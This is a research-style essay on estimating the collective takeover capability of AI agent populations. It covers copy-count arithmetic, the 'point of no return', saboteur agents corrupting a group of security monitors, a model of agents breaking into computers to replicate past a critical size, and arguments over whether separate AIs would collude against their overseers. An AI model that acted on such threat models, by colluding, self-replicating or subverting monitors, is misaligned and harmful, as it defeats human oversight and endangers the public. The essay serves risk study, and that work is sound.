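# Measuring what a whole population of AI agents could do to take over

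## Why a population of AI agents has to be assessed as a whole

Research on the dangers of AI has mostly focused on what a single model can do. A newer question is what many deployed AI agents could achieve if they worked together against human wishes. Companies run very many copies of their models, and the copies can share work, information and access to other computers. Their combined abilities may therefore differ greatly from those measured in a test of one copy.

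An instance is one running copy of an AI model. The model is a large file of numbers that its owner can load onto thousands of machines at once. An agent is an instance that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a bank account. An AI population is all the instances running in a given setting, such as one company, one market or the world, whether or not they share a model or an owner. Such populations are already large. According to *Avalon-M1*, a study of trained agent teams (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at the same time in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 involved 1,200 agents.

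Capability is what a system can do if it tries, and propensity is how likely it is to try. The collective capability of a set of agents is what they can achieve together, as opposed to the best that any one of them can do alone. In a takeover, AI systems gain control over decisive resources or institutions against human wishes. The point of no return is when people can no longer prevent or reverse a takeover, which may be before anyone can see that one is under way.

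Most of the arguments below concern capability and set propensity aside. This is reasonable, since engineers also work out what load would break a bridge without first predicting the traffic. But the separation is not clean, because separate AIs would need both the ability to coordinate and the propensity to collude against the people they work for, and laboratory tests have only begun to measure that propensity.

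### Five quantities

No established formula turns a description of an AI population into an estimate of what it could seize. Five quantities serve to organise the evidence:

- how many instances run at the same time;
- how skilled each of them is at the tasks that matter;
- how well they act together;
- what they can reach, including computers, money, machines and people;
- how strong the opposition is, meaning the people, institutions and other AI systems that would try to stop them.

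Multiplying these measures together would be a mistake. A million instances inside a sealed network might achieve less than a dozen instances that hold the passwords to a bank. A high score on one measure also doesn't imply a high score on another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), a theoretical paper on people who delegate decisions to AI agents, treats individual and collective capability as separate measures that can occur in any combination, since very able agents can get in each other's way and mediocre ones can work well as a team.

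AI agents may be better at teamwork than people are. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that agents can exchange information very fast and may all be copies of one model, which reduces disagreement within the group. A coordinating agent can also, in principle, deal with every member directly, so the group needs fewer layers of management. But Zarov and colleagues warn that running many agents at once does not guarantee useful collaboration, because communication, duplicated work and coordination failures can offset the gains.

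The quantities also affect one another. Agents that earn money can rent computers to run more agents. Zarov and colleagues raise the possibility that if a group performs better as it grows, a more capable group would have a reason to seize resources in order to grow. In that case, the number of agents would affect propensity as well as capability.

### How many copies could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate the first quantity in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He wanted to show that AI could be dangerous even without a single system far more intelligent than any human, which is what earlier writers had mostly imagined. He supposed that AI systems have roughly human abilities, can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and, for whatever reason,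 coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then asked how many of them there would be.

The argument rests on a fact about the economics of AI, which is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Computing work comes in units called FLOP, each of them one arithmetical operation. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI might need, and chose values that fit its arrival around 2036. Training the model takes 10³⁰ FLOP. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the owner repeats the computing effort of the training run, but uses it to run copies, then:

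10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of running time, enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky put that workforce at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

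Since the calculation is a single division, an error in either input passes straight through to the answer:

| Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 30 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | about 30 million |
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | about 3 billion |

The second row matters most, because 10¹⁵ is the central estimate in Cotra's report and Karnofsky used a tenth of it. His conclusion still holds with the central estimate, since thirty million skilled workers would outnumber the US armed forces more than ten times over. He also notes that adopting all of the report's central assumptions would raise the total, because they include a more expensive training run. Only errors of several factors of ten, all in the same direction, would reduce the number to the size of an ordinary company.

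The result is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training run lasted. If it lasted a year, the same machines could run about 300 million copies at once. If it lasted 100 days, the machines must have been faster, and they could run about 1.2 billion.

One reader objected that a developer who had spent everything on training would have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied in the comments on a Cold Takes cross-post that a company that had raised the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. He added that even if it couldn't, computing power keeps getting cheaper, so somebody would soon have twice the resources needed for training. His answer is plausible, but it means the population might not appear on the day the model does.

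Other methods give very different numbers. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the available computing power by the amount that one human-equivalent AI would need, which it estimates in several ways. One example uses the hardware for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the scale projected to be possible around 2030, and counts an AI as one human professional if it produces about 13 tokens, or word-pieces, per second. The population is about 8,000 if the computing power needed per token rises in proportion to the size of the training run, but about 6 billion if it stays where it was for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The essay describes the first assumption as unconvincing, and its final estimate ranges from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions.

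A commenter on the essay argued that if a model leaked onto the internet, or escaped from its developer and began copying itself, the essay should count most of the world's computers rather than only the computing power of one training run. That may be too generous for ordinary economic forecasting, but it is a fair point about an estimate of takeover capability, because such an estimate has to consider escape.

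There are also estimates for existing systems. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimates how many human workers OpenAI's computers could match on the tasks AI could then do. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal that of some 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives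 only about 100,000.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. About half of its computing in 2025 went to running models. Half of 1.7 million chips is about 850,000, while the earlier calculation assumed 480,000 for running models. If everything else stayed the same, the larger number would nearly double the earlier result of 7 million.

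None of these workers could do everything a person can, so 7 million is a count of labour on a limited set of tasks. Epoch AI's workers were less capable than Karnofsky's copies, which he assumed were fully human-level, so number and skill have to be considered separately.

### From one dangerous copy to a million

Even if AI needs a population the size of a country before it is dangerous, as Karnofsky's argument might suggest, people may not have years of warning while that population grows. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* They think a sufficiently intelligent AI would not need large numbers at all. They also argue that with computers, the hard part is to get a task done for the first time,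 and speed and volume follow soon after. Speech recognition and real-time 3D graphics needed the most expensive machines for only a few years. A human population takes decades to raise and educate each generation, whereas a company can copy a trained AI in minutes. So once AIs are capable enough that a million instances could take over, there will probably be a million instances soon after.

As evidence, they estimate that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, within weeks of its release. Epoch AI's figure for the same model is much higher, at 7 million, mainly because it counts the human workers whose output the copies could match, not the copies themselves.

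The argument weakens as models become more expensive to run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 does an hour's worth of human software work for $1 to $10. At those prices, doing the work of a million people around the clock would cost between $9 billion and $88 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a single company could afford such a workforce, and the time between running the first copy and the millionth would be short. But if a model cost $10,000 per hour, a million copies would cost about $88 trillion a year, which is on the scale of the whole world economy. New capabilities often appear first in very expensive systems, and in that case the gap could last for years.

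Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that today's many AI instances do not all work in harmony. Their argument is about how quickly the number of instances can grow, and it does not establish how well they would coordinate or what they could reach. On reach, they add only that AIs could start by using the computers, factories and laboratories that people have already built. Whether an AI population could eventually do without people is a separate question with its own threshold.

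### The point of no return

An estimate of what AIs could do is of little use without some idea of when people would lose the ability to respond. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters to anyone hoping to prevent a takeover comes before the takeover itself. He described the obvious meaning of "AI takeover" as AIs being firmly in political control of the world, ordering people about and holding a monopoly on violence. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, also from 2020, he defined the point of no return as "the day we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk", though he added that it would probably be an extended period rather than a single day. The point of no return is AI-induced if AI brings it about, rather than a nuclear war or a pandemic.

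He gave three examples of how it could come before anything that looks like a takeover, and only the first involves an AI that could defeat humanity in a fight. In that example, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rival developers are too close behind to be talked out of building their own. Conquest might take years after that, but the outcome would already be settled. In the second, many weaker AIs have spread through the economy and made so much money that no government could find the political support to slow things down. In the third, AI-driven persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that nobody could get others to listen to warnings about the risk.

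Kokotajlo's main reason for the early date is that a hostile AI at first only has to neutralise its opposition, rather than conquer anyone, and delay then works in its favour. In 2020 he described that opposition as a tiny group of researchers whom officials could easily be persuaded to ignore. If a flaw in its safety training had made the AI unsafe, it would only need to support the people who already believed the training had worked. This is a much smaller task than transforming the world economy, and it might need very few instances of the AI. Kokotajlo imagines an AI so expensive that it barely affects economic growth, yet clever enough to direct a political faction from behind the scenes.

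Kokotajlo uses European colonisation as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before economic growth accelerates. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to change the direction of events. World economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850, so somebody who watched only the growth figures would have noticed the change a century and a half late. Kokotajlo cautions against relying heavily on such analogies, and he accepts that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates.

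The definition refers to what "we" can still do, so the date depends on who "we" are. A handful of researchers may lose their influence long before a government loses the power to switch off a data centre. There is no single date until someone specifies which people could act and by what means. The strength of the opposition is therefore the most important of the five quantities to include in an assessment. It is also the only one that cannot be estimated at all from the number of copies.

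### Why tests of single models can mislead

Most safety tests still examine one model at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the broadest account of what these tests miss. It describes three kinds of group failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate in ways people do not want, as when competing sellers fix a price. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely, including network effects, selection pressures and emergent agency, where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has.

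One of its experiments gives a small example of how agents that work well individually can fail as a group. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull over to the left. Each convention is sensible on its own, but when the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

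Unlike that experiment, the one Magistrali and Shani (2026) describe in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* included some hostile agents. They set up groups of 12 copies of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, as security monitors who had to decide whether to pass an alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters. Two of the alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing. An agent on its own was about 4 percentage points more likely to dismiss one than the other. In a group whose members could see each other's decisions but not their reasons, small leanings reinforced one another, and the difference grew to 28 points in the opposite direction.

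The researchers then replaced some of the agents with saboteurs that always voted to dismiss, and used the group's behaviour before the attack to predict how far the remaining agents would shift. With four saboteurs among the 12 agents, they forecast an average dismissal probability of 65.4 per cent and measured 65.8 per cent. The group's behaviour was therefore predictable, but only from observations of the group. The experiment was limited in that its instructions rewarded agents for matching their partners, which built in the pressure to conform, and the alert used for these forecasts was a borderline case with no explicit rule to break. It shows that a test of one agent can fail to predict a group, but not how often this happens with stronger models in ordinary use.

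A group of agents can also have abilities that no test of its individual members would reveal. Tomašev and colleagues describe an agent that cannot produce a financial report alone. A second agent finds the news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trends, and the first assembles the report. Hammond and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which separate systems for planning research, predicting molecular properties and synthesising chemicals can together design dangerous compounds. A tester who examined each system separately would find a narrow tool. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

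*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) extends the argument to behaviour, and suggests that agents which avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them inside a network. The experiments it cites show milder behaviour, with agents dividing up a market without instructions to do so and groups developing shared habits and biases. Hammond and colleagues call the discussion of emergent agency in advanced AI quite speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among agents built on language models.

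Assessing agents one at a time can also overstate the danger, because an AI model may have every skill that an attack requires and still pose little danger while only a few copies of it are running. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) explains this with a mathematical model in which agents try to break into computers to run more copies of themselves. When each agent works alone, its chance of success depends only on its own skill, so a population of ten and a population of a thousand either both grow or both shrink. When agents collaborate, the chance of success, *p*(*N*), rises with their number *N*, and each success adds an average of *κ* new agents per existing agent. The population then has a critical size above which it grows unchecked, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

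Suppose, for illustration, that *κ* is 2 and that defenders shut down 10 per cent of the agents between one attempt and the next. The population grows only if 2 × *p*(*N*) is greater than 0.10, which means that more than 5 per cent of attempts must succeed. Ten agents that succeed 2 per cent of the time would therefore shrink in number, while 500 agents of the same kind that succeed 8 per cent of the time would grow.

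A safety verdict on such a model therefore holds only for a stated number of copies, and only as long as someone can keep the number there. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could. He described a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman. The spare computers would still exist, and a single AI that gained access to enough of them could use them to create the missing population. In the terms of *Ecology of AI Agents*, that AI would have to be skilled enough to grow without help. For weaker agents, the outcome depends on how steeply *p*(*N*) rises, and the evidence on teamwork so far is mixed. The agent teams that Zarov and colleagues trained did much better than a single agent at mathematical proofs, but no better at coding.

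## Agent teams at authorised work: how much numbers add

The fullest records of AI teamwork come from jobs that people assigned, because whoever pays for the computing also tracks how much is used. These records show what a team achieved, but rarely how much the number of agents contributed. A hundred agents use roughly a hundred times as much computing as one, so they would get more done even without communicating. To isolate the value of working together, researchers compare the team with an alternative that uses the same amount of computing. This can be a single agent that works for longer, or an equal number of copies that work separately, with only the best answer counted.

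To estimate takeover capability, an assessor could test one agent and calculate what the group could do from the number of attempts, but only if agents in a team did no better than the same agents working separately. Otherwise, the assessor would have to test the team.

### Two computer-checked proofs

Dozens of agents running Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, took 11 days to write a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic released it in September 2026. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents produced about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of code. They proved about 30,300 smaller theorems, and the final proof uses 29,500 of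 them.

People supplied little of the mathematics during the run. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions about near-term tasks. But people did have to fix how the work was organised. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of what had already been done and stopped collaborating effectively. The work succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which were ready for work.

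Anthropic later repeated the job with a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or steering from a researcher. They used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Each agent had its own sealed-off computer, and they divided the work through a shared database. The researchers gave them a head start with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (minor theorems) already proved in the first run.

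The second run was about nine times faster, but the token counts suggest that the larger team explains only part of the difference. The second team was at least ten times the size of the first, yet it produced only about three times as many output tokens an hour (about 70 million, compared with 23 million). The remaining factor of three comes from needing fewer tokens in total, and the newer model and the ready-made lemmas may account for much of that. These runs therefore give no reason to think that a thousand agents did close to a thousand times the work of one, though token output is a rough measure of work because agents also spend time waiting for Lean to check their proofs.

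The other large project of the autumn, a formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, had more human direction. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026), engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. On the project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors and publish the blueprint that they gave the agents at the start (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). People and AI produced the result together, and nobody has measured what either would have managed alone.

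Both jobs were unusually easy to divide. Once the team has fixed the exact wording of a statement, one agent can prove it while another uses it elsewhere. Prove2Me kept statements and proofs in separate files for this purpose. Checking was also easy, because Lean rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so a careless agent could not add a false step to the shared result. Human mathematicians had also already worked out how to prove the results. Claude followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof, and Axiom's agents followed the printed literature, although the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments.

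Few jobs have all these advantages. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents do well at software because programs can check the output and errors show up quickly. They do worse in law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and in long-range planning, where early errors compound and nobody can check whether a plan was the best one. A takeover would involve both kinds of work. An agent that tries to break into a computer soon learns whether it has succeeded, but one that tries to turn a government against regulation may wait months for an ambiguous result. The proof teams' success is therefore better evidence about hacking than about political influence.

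### Comparisons at equal budgets

Controlled experiments show less benefit from teams than the large projects do. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that single agents match or outperform teams on multi-hop reasoning when both may use the same number of thinking tokens. A multi-hop question requires several facts in sequence. For example, to find where a film's director was born, an agent must first find out who directed the film. A single agent can keep everything it has read in view at each step, but a team member working only from a colleague's summary cannot recover what the summary left out.

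The broadest test of ready-made team designs gave a similar result. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Tao Lin (2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten sets of reasoning, coding and tool-use problems. All of them used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the same tools and the same method of counting costs. At most one of the six had higher average accuracy than the single agent. The other five scored 2.56 to 11.29 percentage points lower and cost more relative to their accuracy. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer models trained to work in teams.

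The effect of using a team varies widely between tasks, which averages of this kind don't show. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and design, with standardised token budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and markets separately, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9 per cent higher than the single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step changes what is possible next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower. They also found that once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of a task's problems, using a team stopped helping and sometimes made results worse.

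The best evidence for teamwork comes from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They compared groups of identical agents that shared files and a message log with equal groups whose members worked separately. The agents had no assigned roles and no leader. Each had to choose an approach that no other agent had claimed, report its findings with evidence, and adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal.

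| Task | Best of the separate agents | Communicating team |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle games, 3 agents | 1.4% solved | 4.6% solved |
| Puzzle games, 5 agents | 2.2% solved | 8.0% solved |
| Shrinking a program that reads handwritten digits, 4 agents | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

It took 13 separate agents to match the team of three on the games, and 33 to match the team of five. The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but the extra tokens do not explain the gain, since the pool of 33 used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five. On the third task, which lasted 96 hours, the team also beat the best human solution, which was 2,461 bytes.

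Teamwork did not always help in these experiments. Below about 400,000 output tokens per agent, the separate agents were ahead in the games, because the teams had spent effort on coordination that had not yet helped them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks at a computer's command line, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback the agents get. In a game, completing a level proves that an idea worked, so the other agents can safely copy it. When intermediate results are hard to rank, agents can abandon a good solution for a worse one.

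This explanation also fits earlier work that Park and colleagues review, in which groups of agents deferred to a mistaken majority or compromised between expert and inexpert judgements. It would also explain why the trained teams of Zarov and colleagues in section 1 improved at proofs but not at coding, though nobody has tested it directly on those teams. The evidence is incomplete because Park and colleagues mainly compared teams against separate copies. A single agent given the whole team's budget might do better than the best of several short attempts.

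### Why each further agent adds less

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the classic account of diminishing returns in 1967, when he was considering machines with many processors. Some steps of a job have to wait for others. If *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel, and *N* workers divide that share perfectly, the job runs faster by a factor of:

*S*(*N*) = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *N*)

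Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, of which 95 can be divided among agents and 5 cannot. Ten agents need 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, so they are 6.9 times as fast. A hundred agents need 5.95 hours, and a thousand need just over 5. The job always takes at least 5 hours, however many agents work on it, so the speed-up never exceeds 20 times.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that coordination is free. Suppose instead that each agent adds 36 seconds to the job, or 0.01 hours, because a coordinator has to read its report:

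| Agents | Speed-up, free coordination | Speed-up, 36 seconds per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |

With this small overhead, the fastest team has about 100 members, and a team of 1,000 is slower than a team of ten. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the way a team communicates can matter more than its size. A database that each agent consults only when needed adds far less overhead than a lead agent that reads everything.

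*AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (Han Yangmei, 2026), an article in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, describes how a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI to formalise four of the group theory theorems on which the classification depends. The system ran independent tasks in parallel, but made changes one by one if they could affect the whole project. Working in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast. The finished network has 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependence is 458 levels deep. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the statements it depends on, one agent would need 30,298 steps and unlimited agents would need 458. The maximum speedup would therefore be about 66 times, far above the 4.2 measured.

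Better organisation can recover some of the loss. The coding company Cursor had an older and a newer agent swarm design each build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Removing hardware limits also helps. In Anthropic's preparations for the second Fermat run, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving every agent its own virtual machine solved the problem.

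Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as working efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggling when they have to deal with one another as long-lasting equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. A population that had to organise itself against human wishes might have the same difficulty, unless one agent could take charge.

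A further limit is that team members are often copies of one model. Independent attempts help because one may succeed where another fails, but identical copies tend to fail on the same problems. In the puzzle games, for example, agents working alone completed only three of the 25 games, even with 64 attempts at each. Adding more of these agents would raise the share of games solved towards 12 per cent and then have almost no effect.

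Communication can sometimes overcome this limit. On one game, no lone agent succeeded in 64 attempts, while teams of five completed it in 65 per cent of their trials, probably because each agent had to try something different and could start from the furthest point any other had reached. But the gain was concentrated in a few games. Teams of five completed four of the 25, and on seven they got slightly less far than separate agents. Communication can also spread mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied less in teams where a central coordinator could catch them than among agents whose work nobody compared.

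### More speed or more intelligence

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), the most prominent case against expecting too much from numbers, argues that additional agents mostly add speed. They can finish many jobs sooner, but the gains in solving harder problems, which is what the writer Ramez Naam means by intelligence, diminish very quickly and may reach a limit. He finds that measured gains from up to about 100 agents are far smaller than those forecasters assume when they predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless they became much better at dividing up such problems.

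He also cites his own earlier finding that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. This is weak evidence about teamwork, because experiments also need scarce chips and time. His main argument has stronger evidence, though he wants more experimental data and expects to revise his view as it arrives. He also acknowledges that he is extrapolating to a billion agents from experiments many orders of magnitude smaller.

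The two proof projects fit his account well. The agents translated mathematics that people already understood, and did in days work that was expected to take years. Some of the mathematics was new, such as a result in group theory that Axiom's team needed for its proof, but it arose while people were directing the agents.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026 fits less well, since nobody had solved it before. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports OpenAI's figures of 88 hours from launch to solution and 130 billion output tokens. Across roughly 10,000 agents, 88 hours adds up to about 100 years of working time for a single agent. A large population did take part in solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but without a comparable run by a smaller team, we can't tell how much of the result came from the number of agents and how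 much from the model. Naam could reply that a very good model found the proof and that running many copies only made it faster.

The puzzle games challenge Naam's claim more directly, because the teams and the lone agents used the same model and tools. A team that completes a game in most of its trials, when lone agents failed in all 64 of theirs, has gained more than speed. This supports the idea that adding agents can make harder problems solvable if the agents can recognise progress and pass it on. It does not refute Naam's claim about millions of agents, because the largest of these teams had five members and Park and colleagues expect that returns may diminish beyond that.

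Even if Naam is right, his argument is less reassuring about takeover than about an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires new ideas repeatedly, whereas seizing control might need only familiar skills applied in thousands of places before people can respond. Speed is the main strength of large teams, and the difference between 100 years and 88 hours determines whether a plan is possible. The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay, also suggested that models are improving so steadily that limits on swarms may not matter much. This applies to takeover estimates too, because the benefit of adding agents with today's models may be a poor guide to the benefit with next year's.

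### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Scores measure how well a team did, but not whether its members worked as a unit. Christoph Riedl, a researcher on collective intelligence, proposed a way to test this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). His method looks for information about a group's future that is found in the group as a whole but not in any single member.

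One experiment used a guessing game. In each round every agent picks a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to one another, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond to "too high" by cutting their numbers sharply, the total ends up too low. To do well, the agents have to settle into different roles, with some changing their numbers while others keep theirs the same.

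The analysis starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Riedl calculated how much information the agents' current choices give about what happens next, and split that information into three parts. Redundant information can be found in any of several agents' choices, unique information is found in only one agent's, and synergy is the information found only by looking at several agents together.

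In a simple example of synergy, two agents each toss a fair coin, and the group's next result is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The two coins together determine the result, but knowing only one of them doesn't help predict it, so the pair carries one bit of synergy.

One of his tests applies this idea to the whole group. If *V* is a measure of the group's state, such as its total, and *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on are the choices of individual agents, the test calculates:

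Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − [*I*(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + *I*(*X*₂ now; *V* next) + …]

*I* stands for mutual information. A positive Ψ means that the group's present state predicts its future better than its members' separate predictions added together. If *V* records whether the two coins differ, and this carries over unchanged to the next round, Ψ is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit. If both coins always show the same face, and *V* records that face, each coin reveals the whole result, and Ψ is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1 bit. The formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that holds it, so a negative score does not rule out synergy. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents directly, and checked the results against baselines without coordination. The baselines were needed because agents that react to the same feedback can appear connected when they are not.

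He randomly assigned groups to three versions of the game. In the basic version, the groups showed strong synergy over time, but the agents' choices were poorly aligned with the shared goal. When he gave each agent a personality, the agents developed stable differences in behaviour. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, those differences complemented one another in ways that served the goal.

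The game is very simple, and the basic version shows that a group could score high on synergy in Riedl's test and still be bad at its task. The method is useful for assessing AI populations because it needs only a record of what the agents did, so an assessor could look for signs of coordination even among agents that exchange no messages. A personality and one extra instruction were enough to produce a form of coordination that an assessor would have missed by examining only the basic version. The model and the number of copies stayed the same.

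## Laboratory tests of collusion between agents

A team of agents that proves theorems for its owner could use the same teamwork against that owner, or against other people, if its members were willing to collude. People have long argued about whether separate AIs would collude. Researchers now also run experiments to test whether agents can collude when told to, whether colluding makes them more capable, and whether they collude without being told to.

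### Would separate AIs combine against people?

The engineer Eric Drexler is the leading advocate of the view that people can prevent collusion between AIs. In an argument titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", he considers oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. He stresses that his argument depends on how people arrange the AIs and does not assume any limit on their intelligence. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, he distinguishes many instances of one system from a set of diverse systems that compete, have different roles and check one another as adversaries.

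Suppose a developer asks one AI to design a vaccine, a second to look for faults in the design, and a third to look for faults the second missed. To deceive the developer, all three would have to take part, and each would have to trust the others to keep quiet. If systems decide independently, a plot becomes more fragile as it needs more of them. With 20 systems that each have a 90 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. But if the 20 systems always decide alike, the chance is 90 per cent. Much of the dispute is about which case is closer to the truth.

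Copies of a single model share whatever goals their training produced, and one copy can predict what another will do by working out what it would do in the same position. Two copies might therefore act together without exchanging a message. The prediction is less reliable when the copies have different instructions or information, as when one keeps a company's accounts and the other audits them.

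Even some people who find Drexler's argument convincing think it holds only with careful design and many systems. They expect that two very capable AIs set against each other in a debate would probably learn to collude. Others doubt that anyone will prove the matter either way. One can easily imagine a superintelligent AI betraying the others in its group, but the traitor would not necessarily help people.

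Another objection to the idea of a united AI population is that the AIs have different owners. AIs that belong to rival firms cannot inspect each other's workings, while each owner can inspect its own AI and has a commercial reason to keep it obedient. Any method that lets AIs establish trust may also help the people watching them, since an investigator could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. This objection is strong against stories in which all the world's AIs suddenly unite, but weaker where agents from many firms mix. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has full control only when it governs every agent in a system. It lacks that control in a marketplace it shares with others, and no central authority has it on the open internet. A firm could watch its own agent closely and still miss what other agents had arranged among themselves.

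### How to put a number on collusion

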